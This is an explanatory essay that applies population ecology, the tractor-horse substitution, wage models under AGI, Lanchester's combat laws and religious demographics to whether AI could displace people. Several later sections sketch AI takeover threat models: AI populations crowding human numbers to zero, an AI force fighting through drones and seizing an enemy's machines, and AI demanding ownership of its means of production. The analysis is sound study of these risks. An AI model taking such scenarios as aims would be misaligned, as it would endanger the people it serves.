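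Levine and HilleRisLambers (2009), in *The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity*, tried to remove stabilisation from a real community. They sowed plots in California with equal weights of seed from ten annual plants. In some plots, they resowed each year in the proportions that the plants had produced. In the others, they used the proportions that a model predicted if every species limited its rivals as strongly as itself. After two generations, diversity (measured by the number of species and how evenly they were represented) was a third lower in the second group. Over a longer period, the model projected that a single species of sage would make up 99.9% of the community within 15 to 29 years, depending on the method.

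The lower diversity in the second group follows partly from the model, since the model set the sowing rates. A companion experiment provides more direct evidence. The researchers varied each species' share of the community from 1% to 100% and found that populations grew faster when they were rare, as stabilisation requires. *Niche and neutral controls over the coexistence of serpentine annual plants* reports that the effect varied among species and was very weak in *Micropus californicus*, which germinates so few of its seeds that competition hardly affects most of them.

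Other researchers have estimated the overlap and the ratio directly. Barabás and colleagues summarise a study of long-lived plants in five North American grasslands that tracked individual plants for 13 to 40 years. The average overlap was 0.29 and the average ratio was 1.5, well below the limit of about 3.4 for coexistence at that overlap. (The review gives the limit as 4.76, which would require an overlap of 0.21.) For algae in laboratory vessels, nearly all the ratios were below 1.3, but the overlaps ranged from 0.65 to 1.1, and only about half of the species were expected to coexist.

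The theory often predicts exclusion where species visibly live together. In one study of Californian annual plants, most pairs did not meet its conditions for coexistence. *The dimensionality of plant–plant competition* notes that models fitted to field data very rarely predict coexistence. Barabás and colleagues attribute this partly to measuring competition at a single time and place, which misses any effects that depend on fluctuation. Some of the species may also be dying out too slowly for anyone to have noticed. The weaker species could persist under the first explanation but would disappear under the second, and a short experiment can't distinguish the two.

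Forecasting when a species will disappear is a stricter test. In *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction*, Terry (2024) kept 240 small populations of a fruit fly from cool highlands and warmed them by an average of 0.4°C per generation. Half of them also competed with a heat-tolerant lowland fly. The temperature rose steadily for some populations, while for others it also fluctuated randomly.

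| Warming | Competitor | Observed extinction (generation) | Coexistence theory | Direct simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Yes | 6.1 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Variable | Yes | 5.8 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Steady | No | 7.6 | – | 6.3 |
| Variable | No | 5.6 | – | 5.7 |

Direct simulation came closer on average, but under steady warming it predicted the same extinction time with and without the competitor, whereas the real populations died out about a generation and a half sooner when they had one. Coexistence theory accounted for the harm from competition, but it predicted extinction too late, by almost two generations in six. This is surprising because the theory predicts when a population stops being able to recover, and extinction should come some time after that. The likely reason is that the populations averaged only about 20 females, so many died out by chance while, according to the theory,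 they could still have recovered.

### What this would mean for people and AI

AI limits itself more than it limits people when it runs short of something people don't need to live, such as memory chips. How much this protects people depends on how strong AI becomes. In the earlier example, the world could sustain a trillion AI instances alone or 10 billion people alone. If each instance takes up 0.005 of the room one person needs, and each person takes up half the room an instance needs, the overlap is 0.05, and people can persist as long as AI's ratio is below 20. The ratio here is 10, so people persist, though their number settles at about 5 billion.

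If new chips and power stations then double the number of instances the world can sustain, the ratio reaches 20 and the human population falls to zero, even though each instance takes no more than before. Each further doubling would require halving an instance's effect on people just to stay at that limit. At a ratio of 1,000, the overlap has to be below 0.001 for people to persist. If the ratio keeps growing, it will eventually be too high for any fixed overlap above zero. Shortages of energy and materials would eventually stop its growth, but possibly not before it passed the limit.

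An AI that becomes more intelligent, for example by getting better at proving theorems, becomes a stronger competitor in this sense only if that leads to more hardware or to each instance taking more of what people need. Greater intelligence probably would lead to more hardware, because more capable systems earn more.

The distinction between stabilising and equalising also applies to policy. A flat tax on each AI instance is equalising because it makes AI a weaker competitor. If AI and people needed exactly the same things and AI remained stronger after the tax, people would still decline, but more slowly. A tax whose rate rises with the total number of instances is also stabilising, because each new instance raises the tax on all the others.

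Reserving land, water and power for people would go further. If the reserve could support 3 billion people, about that many could persist however many AI instances ran elsewhere, because the instances' total effect on people would no longer grow with their number. The weak point is enforcement, because a larger gap in ability would make it easier for AI systems, or the people who own them, to buy up the reserve or get the rules changed.

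Fluctuating conditions are a less promising source of protection for people. People live long enough to survive a few bad years, and a fault that shut down most AI systems might give them good ones. But saved weights can also last through bad years, as dormant seeds do. A company can switch off a model and restart it unchanged a decade later, so AI can survive bad periods at least as well as people can.

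People are also already numerous, an advantage that the invasion test ignores. *Backward bifurcations in spatial replicator models* (2026) shows that when conditions vary from place to place, a species that could not establish itself from a few members may still persist if its starting population is above some threshold. Eight billion people might be above such a threshold, but nobody knows where it would lie.

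The most serious objection to applying the theory to AI is that nobody can yet measure AI's own carrying capacity or its effect on human numbers. The first can't be measured because AI has never run without people to maintain it. The second is too small to detect, and any estimate could be out of date by the next model release. Even in Terry's experiment, with two species in identical vials and more than 58,000 flies counted, the forecast was off by a third.

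So any specific value for the ratio or the overlap between people and AI is a guess, including those in the example above. Researchers can, however, measure how much land, water and electricity AI uses in total and how quickly each use is growing. In the equations, people's survival depends on the product α₂₁K₁, the amount of their room that AI would fill at its own carrying capacity. Tracking AI's total resource use would give some warning even if nobody could separate overlap from ability.

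## What does the disappearance of the draft horse show?

The number of horses and mules on American farms fell by almost nine-tenths between 1918 and 1960, even though their feed got cheaper, so tracking resource use would have given no warning of the decline. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human labour would lose its role in production much as horses had lost theirs to tractors. Economists still disagree about whether the comparison holds.

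### The Fisher–Pry model

In *A simple substitution model of technological change* (1971), Fisher and Pry applied the logistic law for shares to technologies. The new technology's odds, meaning its share divided by the old technology's share, grow exponentially at a constant rate b. Going from 10% to 90% of total use multiplies the odds by 81, which takes a time of about 4.4/b. Fisher and Pry reported that the curve fitted a wide variety of past substitutions "remarkably well".

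Tractors are a good case to check because *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) estimates how much pulling power tractors and draft animals supplied on American farms. The last column below gives the best-fitting Fisher–Pry curve.

| Year | Animal power (million horsepower) | Tractor power (million horsepower) | Tractors' share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% | 12% |
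| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% | 34% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% | 66% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% | 97% |

The fitted rate is 0.133 per year, so tractors take 33 years to go from 10% to 90%. Forecasting this growth would have been harder than fitting a curve to it afterward. A curve drawn through the 1920 and 1930 figures alone has a rate of 0.17 and reaches 90% in 1945. Tractors didn't reach 90% until about 1952, partly because the Depression cut sales.

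The date of the replacement also depends on what one counts. Tractors supplied half of all farm pulling power by about 1934, but it took until about 1951 for half of farms to have one. Horses' share of new pulling capacity fell much earlier, and was usually only 15% to 30% by the mid-1920s. Old horses kept working for years after most farmers had stopped investing in new ones.

The model does worse when more than two technologies compete, or when the old one finds new customers. Coal's share of the world's energy fell for decades as oil and gas spread, then rose again after 2000 as China industrialised. A Fisher–Pry curve never reverses. Robinson, in *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution and Technological Change*, argues more generally that simple competitive models are misleading because technologies also complement one another. Many farms used both kinds of power, and in 1940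 about four-fifths of those with tractors still kept horses or mules.

Because the model tracks shares, it also omits growth in total power. Between 1920 and 1960, farms gained almost five horsepower in tractors for every one they lost in animals, so most tractor power added to the total instead of replacing animal power.

### Why the horses disappeared

Horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960. Tractors increased from 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, and Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that they outnumbered the animals that year. The change came sooner in towns. The number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, while registered cars and trucks rose from about half a million to 20 million.

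Horses and tractors did not compete for food, since tractors ate none. White points out in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* that draft animals ate more than a fifth of the food they helped to grow. As tractors freed land and raised output, crop prices fell and horses became cheaper to feed. If food had limited the number of horses, as it did for Gause's *Paramecium*, cheaper feed should have helped them.

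But people controlled the horses' breeding. Around 1920 the country had more than 8 million geldings (castrated males) and only 129,000 stallions. Breeders responded to the price of a grown horse compared with the cost of raising one. Adjusted for inflation, horse prices more than halved between 1915 and 1925. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10% fall in the ratio of price to cost reduced the number of colts per horse by 7% to 9%.

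By 1931 breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the population. That shortfall of 650,000 was 3.4% of the 19.1 million animals then on farms. Their numbers fell by 2.7% a year over the next decade, so the shortfall in births was enough to explain the decline. The average animal was about 9 years old in 1923 and over 12.5 in 1935.

Slaughter played a small part at first. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reports that federally inspected plants slaughtered about 19,000 horses and mules in 1940, or 6% of the 314,000 "disappearing" from farms. The 314,000 appears to be the net fall after births, so slaughter made up an even smaller share of all deaths. By 1956 slaughter equalled almost half of the net fall.

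In terms of the competition equations, tractors lowered the horses' carrying capacity, the number of animals whose work paid for their keep. Horses also became cheaper to buy and feed, which slowed their replacement for a while. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, horse prices halved between 1920 and 1925, though barely 1% of farms there had a tractor. Tractors elsewhere had made horses cheap, which gave southern farmers less reason to switch.

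Horses also lost their work one task at a time. Early tractors could plough but not weed between rows of growing corn or cotton. A tractor designed for that job appeared in the mid-1920s, and rubber tyres made tractors useful for hauling in the 1930s. By the early 1940s, most farms had no task left that required a horse.

The population later recovered because owners wanted horses for recreation, so its size still depended on their demand. In 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines, nearly all for recreation, and more of them lived on farms than in 1960.

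### Wages when machines can do every task

People sell their work, as owners sold the work of horses, so a machine that does the same work more cheaply can lower the price of that work. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how far wages could fall. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do every task people can. They divide all work into small tasks and rank the tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. Output requires some of every task. Labour and capital are interchangeable, unit for unit, in tasks that machines can do, and people must do the rest.

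The following figures come from their equations, for a hypothetical economy with nine units of capital per worker in which tasks substitute for one another only weakly (an elasticity of 0.5).

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
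| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

Automation at first raises wages, because people are scarce in the tasks that machines cannot do and those tasks limit total output. Once machines can do most tasks, wages fall because too many workers are left for the few tasks that remain. More capital can reverse the fall as long as some tasks still need people. With 18 units of capital per worker instead of nine, the wage at 90% automation would be 3.3, but at 100% it stays at 1.0 however many machines there are.

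Wages can therefore rise forever if enough human tasks will always be too complex to automate. Korinek and Suh think that limits on the brain's computing power are a reason to consider the case in which all human tasks can eventually be automated. In their simulations of full automation within 5 or 20 years, output grows about ten times as fast as it would on past trends, but wages collapse.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more cheerful-sounding conclusion. Once AI can do all work, a person's wage settles at the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Labour's share of income tends to zero, but total wages are at least as high as before AGI. He argues that a small group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so if they earn more outside it, AI has not made them worse off.

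The two results are compatible because Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power. That is the first row of the table, where the wage is no higher than in the last. Workers today are between those two rows, and machines already raise their pay, so their wages could fall a great deal without contradicting his theorem. He also finds that total wages can drop suddenly during the transition if computing power is plentiful, because firms then automate each kind of work as soon as AI methods make it possible. If computing power limits automation instead, total wages rise smoothly.

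His figures give a rough idea of when labour's share would become small. If a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second, 8 billion people have between 80,000 and 8 million times the world's computing capacity, which a 2023 estimate put at 10²¹ calculations per second. That capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match theirs, and then about seven more times to reduce labour's share to 1%, assuming AI could do all work by then.

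### Comparative advantage

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. In his example, a unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value in a doctor's appointment and $2,000 in electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces only $200 in the same appointment. As long as computing power is limited, the human should still do the appointment, because using AI there gives up $2,000 to gain $1,000. The human has a comparative advantage in medicine, meaning that less value is lost elsewhere when the human does it.

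The example depends on engineering still being worth $2,000 when more computing power becomes available. Suppose AI has done so much engineering that another unit of computing power there adds only $900. Some AI will then be used in medicine instead, and a human who does a fifth as much as the AI can charge about a fifth of what a unit of computing power costs, or $180. If a unit cost $50, the human would earn $10. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* uses horses to make the general point that comparative advantage does not guarantee as many jobs as there are people, or pay above subsistence. Horses are still used in entertainment, but in far smaller numbers.

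Smith replies that the price of computing power will not collapse, because a richer society keeps finding more valuable uses for it. Restrepo's equations partly support him. In the simplest version of Restrepo's model, the price settles at a fixed level and wages stop growing. If AI also does scientific research, each unit of computing power becomes more productive and wages keep rising, though more slowly than output. For example, if computing power grows by 30% a year and β, which measures how quickly discoveries get harder, is 3, wages grow by 10% a year and output by 40%.

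Both arguments fail if people cannot outbid AI's owners for scarce resources. People in Restrepo's zone without AI would need land and energy, and would have to outbid AI's owners for them if they were scarce. Smith thinks horses lost out because they competed for urban land and for the time people spent looking after them. He grants that people could lose in a similar way if energy could easily be turned into more computing power, since AI's owners might then bid up the price of energy until others could not afford food. He doubts this is close, because chip factories are very expensive and their cost has kept rising. But in a 2026 repost, Smith describes the essay as a case for some limit on the energy and land that data centres use.

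### What people have that horses lacked

A horse lived on what its owner chose to spend on it, but people can own the machines that replace them. In the last row of the table, capital earns nine-tenths of output. If every worker owned an equal share of the capital, each would receive 10 units in total, ten times as much as before automation. If a few people owned all of it, everyone else would live only on the wage, which is 1 unit in both cases.

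People also decide for themselves whether to have children, so a fall in the value of their work would not reduce births the way falling horse prices led breeders to produce fewer foals. Human numbers could still fall if wages dropped below subsistence and people had no other means of support.

Voters can act before that happens. Korinek and Suh consider reserving some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing. Slowing automation could also raise wages, but it would reduce output. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. Horses had no comparable protection. The Horse Association of America campaigned against tractors, but it argued that buying them bankrupted farmers.

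These differences are good reasons to reject the horse comparison as a forecast of human population, but weaker reasons to reject it as a forecast of wages. They also depend on people keeping both their property and their political power. Smith himself worries that AI could successfully demand to own its means of production, in which case the profits would no longer go to people.

### Fitting competition equations to China's economy

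Wang and Hu (2026), in *Governance of Technological Transition*, tried to measure the relationship directly by fitting Lotka–Volterra equations to Chinese data for 2016 to 2023, pairing AI capital first with physical capital and then with labour. They measured labour by the total urban wage bill and AI capital by the size of the AI market, for which they used funds raised by AI companies as a proxy. In both pairs, AI was the "prey". More AI capital was associated with faster growth in physical capital and wages, which in turn slightly slowed the growth of AI capital.

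If this were right, AI would be raising Chinese wages, but the fitted numbers are hard to believe. They imply that without crowding or AI, the wage bill would multiply 88-fold in a year, when it actually grew about 10% a year. They also imply that without AI it would have levelled off at about 24,000 billion yuan, barely above its 2016 value of 22,770 billion. AI would then have to account for about 95% of the rise to 44,650 billion by 2023, when AI capital was only 214 billion. By then, AI capital had already passed the levels at which it settles in the two models, 198 and 187 billion.

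The equation's close fit to the wage bill is weak evidence that it is right. Wang and Hu report an average error of 1.75%, but a simple assumption of 10% growth every year, with no AI in the equation, predicts each year's figure from the last with an average error of about 2.3%. When two series both rise for eight years, almost any equation linking them will fit, and ordinary economic growth could be driving both.

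Their policy advice also relies on a mislabelled coefficient. They conclude that wages depend mainly on how AI is deployed, because the long-run wage bill is most sensitive to the coefficient they label as AI's effect on labour. In their equations, that coefficient measures labour's effect on AI.

Even a good fit of this kind would not identify the mechanism. The same equations fitted to tractors and horses could show strong competition, even though the two shared no food. A wage bill can also rise while jobs disappear, because it depends on pay as well as the number of people employed. Better evidence would come from comparing many industries or regions that adopted AI at different times, and from testing whether equations fitted to the early years predict the later ones.

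## How much do numbers count in open conflict?

Tractors replaced horses without fighting, and *Paramecium aurelia* displaced its rival mostly by eating the food they shared. A population can also shrink because another population kills its members. In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published two laws for how casualties in battle depend on numbers, a problem M. Osipov had worked on independently in Russia. Outnumbering an enemy helps much more under one law than under the other.

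### Two laws of attrition

A red army and a green army have R and G fighters left at any moment. Each red fighter disables r green fighters per day, and each green fighter disables g red fighters per day. These two rates are the sides' fighting effectiveness.

Suppose first that every fighter can aim at any enemy. Red's losses then depend on how many greens are shooting, and not on how many reds there are to hit:

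dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Dividing the first equation by the second gives rR dR = gG dG, and integrating both sides gives

rR² − gG² = constant

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive, so red cannot reach zero. An army's strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, which is Lanchester's square law.

If 2,000 reds fight 1,000 equally effective greens, R² − G² starts at 3,000,000 and stays there throughout the fight. When the last green falls, R² is therefore 3,000,000, so about 1,732 reds survive. Red loses about 268 fighters while destroying 1,000, because its lead in firepower keeps widening as the greens fall.

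The linear law describes fights in which the larger side cannot concentrate its attacks. Lanchester had in mind hand-to-hand combat, where each fighter meets one enemy and the rest wait their turn. The law also fits artillery that fires blindly into an area, because shells hit more people when more people are there. With artillery, both sides' losses are proportional to R × G, and rR − gG stays constant. *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals* (Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons, 2003) shows that the same quantity stays constant in a series of duels, so in both cases a side's strength is its effectiveness times its numbers.

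The table gives the result when 2,000 reds fight 1,000 greens to the finish.

| Effectiveness of each green, compared with a red | Survivors under the square law | Survivors under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,732 reds | 1,000 reds |
| 2 | 1,414 reds | None (a draw) |
| 3 | 1,000 reds | 333 greens |
| 4 | None (a draw) | 500 greens |
| 5 | 447 greens | 600 greens |

The larger side benefits from the square law only if all its fighters take part at once. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) works through the third row of the table, where each green is worth three reds. If the greens can fight the reds in two separate groups of 1,000, they win both battles and have 577 fighters left. Splitting an army into N equal parts that fight one after another divides its strength by N. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (Slavík and Švígler, 2026) proves that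 a commander who must distribute troops among several battlefields in advance inflicts the most losses by sending each battlefield either just enough troops to destroy the enemy there or none, with at most one exception.

### Ants, termites and fish

In 1993 the biologists Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge suggested that Lanchester's laws could explain how ants fight. *A show of force in the colonies* (O'Connell, 1993) reports that they applied the square law to army ants, which send up to 200,000 small workers to raid colonies of a few thousand. Slave-making ants, which are usually outnumbered, release chemicals that mimic their victims' alarm signals. The confused defenders cannot fight together, so the slave-makers can defeat them in one-on-one fights.

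These explanations fit habits that biologists already knew about, so they do not test the laws. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons noted that nobody had compared the predicted casualties with those in real animal fights. They also doubted that the square law would hold. An ant with stronger jaws is better at both killing and defending itself, whereas a rifle does not protect its user from bullets. Space around an opponent is also limited, so the tenth attacker adds less than the second did. In one version of their model, strength is numbers times the square of effectiveness, so a side outnumbered two to one needs fighters only 1.41 times as effective to draw.

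Plowes and Adams (2005) made the first such comparison, in *An empirical test of Lanchester's square law*, by staging battles between groups of fire ants in different ratios. A group's strength rose roughly in proportion to its numbers, as under the linear law. Clifton (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite*, reports 27 battles between termite colonies, with 40 workers against 10 or 25 against 25. If the workers were equally effective, a group of 40 that killed 10 opponents should lose one or two workers under the square law and 10 under the linear law. The larger side had a disproportionate advantage, but a smaller one than the square law predicts. Video also showed that each termite killed more effectively when it had nestmates nearby, which is a different cause from the one Lanchester assumed.

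The shape of the battlefield also affects how much numbers count. Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, tested this with a video game and then with ants. In the game, a few strong knights could beat up to 50 weaker swordsmen on open ground. Where barriers of water funnelled the attackers, nine knights could beat up to 70. Lanchester's laws allow a much bigger change. If nine knights can just beat 50 swordsmen under the square law, each knight is worth about 31 swordsmen, and the nine could beat nearly 280 in one-on-one duels. Both battlefields were therefore probably somewhere between Lanchester's extremes.

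In the ant battles, the researchers put 20 Australian meat ants against up to 200 Argentine ants, a much smaller invasive species that always loses one-on-one. Fewer meat ants died when narrow wooden strips divided the floor of the container. *Ant warfare* (2023), by the same researchers, suggests that this could help explain why invasive ants do so well on disturbed land, where people have cleared the undergrowth and debris. Leaving debris on the ground might then help the native species. The experiment shows that open ground favours the more numerous side, but not that a side's strength rises with the square of its numbers.

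Fire ants give a similar result. *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat* compared colonies of equal total weight, and those with fewer, larger workers suffered more deaths in open arenas than in tunnels. Cerny (2018) found support for the linear law among coral reef fish, but body size alone predicted the dominant species better than either law did.

### Twentieth-century battles

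The square law should fit human battles better, since soldiers with guns can concentrate their fire. The usual example is J. H. Engel's 1954 analysis of Iwo Jima, in which the law fitted closely. But Engel had daily figures only for the American side, so he could barely test the law against Japanese losses.

Later researchers had daily figures for both sides at Kursk, the tank battle of 1943, and in the Ardennes in 1944–45. Lucas and Turkes found in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004) that neither law fitted well, nor did a third, "logarithmic" law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers. With the right coefficients, all three gave about the same result. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on data from the Institute's own researchers, none of which established the square law.

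*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reviews how much of the variation in daily losses each law accounts for. In one analysis of the troops actually fighting at Kursk, the linear law accounted for 62% and the square law for 29%. Dividing the battle into four phases, such as attack and withdrawal, raised the figure to about 80% for every law. But the average losses in each phase, with no information about the numbers on each side, also accounted for about 80%.

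Pincombe and colleagues' own analysis counts more directly against the square law. On days when the Soviets had more troops relative to the Germans, they also lost more relative to them, which is the opposite of what the law predicts. Commanders may have sent extra troops where they expected heavy losses, though Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern. They also found that, after the first three days, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers fighting. Soviet losses did closely follow German ammunition use multiplied by Soviet numbers, so the linear law fits fairly well if one measures German strength by ammunition fired instead of number of soldiers.

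MacKay did not expect the square law to fit well. It describes one continuous free-for-all, where data are hard to collect, and the battles with good records were probably a series of smaller engagements. The poor fits are therefore weak evidence about what happens when two groups shoot at each other in the open, but better evidence against predicting a whole campaign by squaring the number of soldiers.

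### When one side can replace its losses

Lanchester's original equations have no reinforcements, so both armies can only shrink. Suppose that red instead receives p new fighters a day and green receives none:

dR/dt = p − gG

The same method as before shows that red wins if

R₀√r > (G₀ − p/g)√g

where R₀ and G₀ are the starting numbers. The reinforcements have the same effect on who wins as removing p/g greens before the battle. If p/g is larger than G₀, red wins however few fighters it starts with.

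For example, suppose 1,000 reds face 2,000 greens, and each fighter disables 0.1 enemies a day. Red loses 200 fighters on the first day. If red gets exactly 100 replacements a day, the battle ends in a stalemate in which the remaining greens destroy new reds as fast as they arrive. With 110 a day, red shrinks to about 440 fighters, recovers, and wins after a month with nearly 1,200 left. It loses about 3,260 fighters, far more than the 2,000 it defeats. Replacing just over half of its initial losses helps red as much here as making each of its fighters four times as effective.

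If new fighters can instead only come from existing ones, a losing army also has fewer members to copy. The 1,000 reds would have to double every 4.6 days to hold out, or every 1.7 hours if greens outnumbered them a hundred to one. A small population therefore gains much more by multiplying before a fight than during it. Seven doublings in peacetime would turn that hundred-to-one disadvantage into a small lead, and under the square law each doubling quadruples the population's strength.

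Both sides may also recover between battles. In *A theoretical analysis of complex armed conflicts*, each side's numbers follow the logistic equation when it has no enemies. If losses follow the linear law, adding logistic growth to both sides gives exactly the Lotka–Volterra competition equations, so the invasion test applies as before.

With aimed fire, a rare population always shrinks, because it can add only a few recruits while the established population's fire stays just as heavy. Neither side can therefore pass the invasion test. This favours people, who are already numerous, but it assumes that the established population can find the newcomers and starts shooting while they are still few. Newcomers that hide well suffer losses closer to those predicted by the linear law. AI systems that people pay for and rely on could become very numerous before anyone thought of fighting them.

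### What copying adds

An AI instance can fight only through machines such as drones, so p is the rate at which factories deliver those machines, not the rate at which anyone can copy the software. Ten thousand instances that share a hundred drones can fire only as often as the hundred drones can. An enemy can also destroy factories, which lowers p for the rest of the war rather than removing one drone at a time.

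Extra instances could still make each drone more effective. MacKay works out a similar trade-off for armies, in which some troops support the fighters instead of fighting. If each fighter's effectiveness is proportional to the number of support troops per fighter, an army is strongest when half its members are support troops. By the same reasoning, a military with a fixed budget should spend half on drones and half on the computers that direct them. But effectiveness would probably not keep rising in proportion to computing power, and the best share for computers would then be smaller.

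The ability to copy software matters more for an AI force's skill than for its numbers. *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success* (Green, Thompson and Cant, 2022) analysed 19 years of fights between groups of wild banded mongooses. The number of males in a group and the age of its oldest male had the most influence on which side won. Age may have mattered because old males had fought so often. An army that loses its veterans can take years to train replacements, but a new drone can run the same software as the one it replaces, updated with anything other drones have learned since. An AI force could therefore stay effective through heavy losses, as long as it had enough replacement machines.

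Software could also gain machines by taking over the enemy's instead of building more. If two sides have 1,000 drones each and one takes control of 200 of the other's, it has 1,200 against 800. Under the square law, it is then 2.25 times as strong. How often such an attack would succeed depends on the security of particular systems, which attrition equations don't model.

### Surprise and coordination

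In Lanchester's equations, both sides start shooting at the same moment and continue until one has nobody left. A surprise attack that disabled half of an enemy's weapons would cut the enemy's strength to a quarter under the square law, but the equations don't predict whether the attack would work. Real armies also usually surrender or retreat long before all their soldiers are dead, so they can lose a war with most of their members alive.

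The equations also assume that every member of a side takes part, which is harder for large groups to achieve. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* (Gareta García, van de Waal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of conflicts between animal groups. Larger groups won more often than expected by chance in 25 of them, and smaller groups won more often in only one, a study of vervet monkeys. Larger vervet groups spread out more as they feed, and in further observations the less scattered group was more likely to win.

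Eight billion people are spread much more widely than any troop of monkeys, and they belong to nearly two hundred countries that do not all cooperate. If an enemy could fight those countries one at a time, people would have only a small fraction of the strength their total number suggests. AI instances built on the same model might agree on a plan more easily, but an attack on a shared security flaw could disable all of them at once.

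## Can birth rates and conversion replace a population without conflict?

A group can come to outnumber its neighbours without fighting them or using up their resources, either by raising more children who stay in the group or by winning over other people's children. The populations here are groups of people who share a religion or way of life, so one can lose members to another without anyone dying.

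### Births and retention

If women in a group have f children each, and a fraction q of those children stay as adults, the group multiplies each generation by

(f/2) × q

This assumes that members marry one another and that no children die. With six children per woman and 85% retention, the group grows 2.55-fold per generation. At that birth rate, it would stop growing only if retention fell to 33%.

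Growing 2.55-fold per 27-year generation means doubling about every 20 years. Suppose such a group starts at 1% of the total, beside a majority whose numbers stay constant. To reach half, it has to grow 99-fold, which takes 6.6 doublings, or about 130 years. The majority declines only as a share of the total.

The majority would grow in number, because the children who leave the group join it. Each member of the group adds 0.45 leavers to the majority per generation. If there are x people in the majority for each member of the group, the next generation has x + 0.45 people in the majority for every 2.55 in the group. The ratio stops changing when x is 0.29, so the majority's share settles at about 22%. Even if women in the majority had only one child each, its share would settle at 18%. A group with higher birth rates therefore cannot completely replace another culture while some of the group's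 children keep leaving for that culture.

Conversion matters most when a group is small. If a group makes up 1% of the total and one in a hundred of the majority's children join it, the group nearly doubles. If the two populations are equal in size, the same rate of joining enlarges the group by only 1%.

### The Amish and the Haredim

The Amish, a Christian group in North America that avoids much modern technology, numbered 421,200 in June 2026. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) attributes their growth to families averaging five or more children, at least 85% of whom stay Amish. The director of the centre that compiles the profile told the radio station WYSU (2024) that families have six to seven children and nearly 90% stay. If a generation lasts 25 years, the population would double in 23 years on the first set of figures and in about 16 on the second.

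The usual estimate is that the Amish population doubles every 20 years. *How Do I Count Thee?* found doubling times close to that for most measures, including households and church districts. But growth seems to be slowing. The table combines the college's figures with earlier ones that Holmes reports in *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000*.

| Period | Amish population | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
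|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–2000 | 5,000 to 177,910 | 3.6% | 19 years |
| 2000–2017 | 177,910 to 318,390 | 3.4% | 20 years |
| 2017–2026 | 318,390 to 421,200 | 3.1% | 22 years |
| 2025–2026 | 410,955 to 421,200 | 2.5% | 28 years |

The last row covers a single year of estimates, so it may overstate the slowdown. The Amish are about 0.12% of the US population. If the rest of the population stayed constant, they would reach half of the total in about 190 years by doubling every 20 years, or in about 270 years by doubling every 28. Farmland is one constraint on their growth. Amish people found new settlements partly to find affordable land, and the Amish groups with the fewest farmers also tend to have lower fertility and retention.

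The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are a much larger share of Israel's population. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) puts them at 1.31 million, or 12.9% of the population, with 6.2 children per woman. It estimates that 13.5% of young Haredim leave, that 1.5% of other young Jews join, and that the Haredi population grows by 3.45% a year. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) gives a higher count of 1.45 million, or 14.3% of the population, and faster growth of 4.2% a year. Both reports find that fertility has fallen. Cahaner and Malach's figures show a drop from 7.5 children per woman in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023.

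Forecasts have fallen as well. The political scientist Eric Kaufmann predicted in 2009 that Haredim would form a majority soon after 2050, according to the Belfer Center's *Demographic Projections Predict Fundamentalist Populations Surpassing Secular Counterparts*. The official medium projection is that they will make up 32% of the population in 2065. Regev and Miletzky expect about 23% if fertility stays at 6.2 children per woman, and 18% if it averages 5. The Taub Center, an Israeli research institute, also expects slower growth than the official projection, because more pupils move from religious schools to less religious ones than in the opposite direction.

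The majority's growth also delays any takeover. Non-Haredi Jews increase by 1.49% a year and Arab Israelis by 2.34%. The Haredi population doubles in about 20 years at its current rate, but its ratio to non-Haredi Jews takes 36 years to double. If all three rates stayed constant, Haredim would become the majority in about 2143, when Israel would have 143 million people, 14 times today's population. Long before then, crowding and housing costs would probably change how many children people have. Projections of this kind usually fail because they hold birth and retention rates constant for a century or more, even though the projected growth would change the conditions that made those rates possible.

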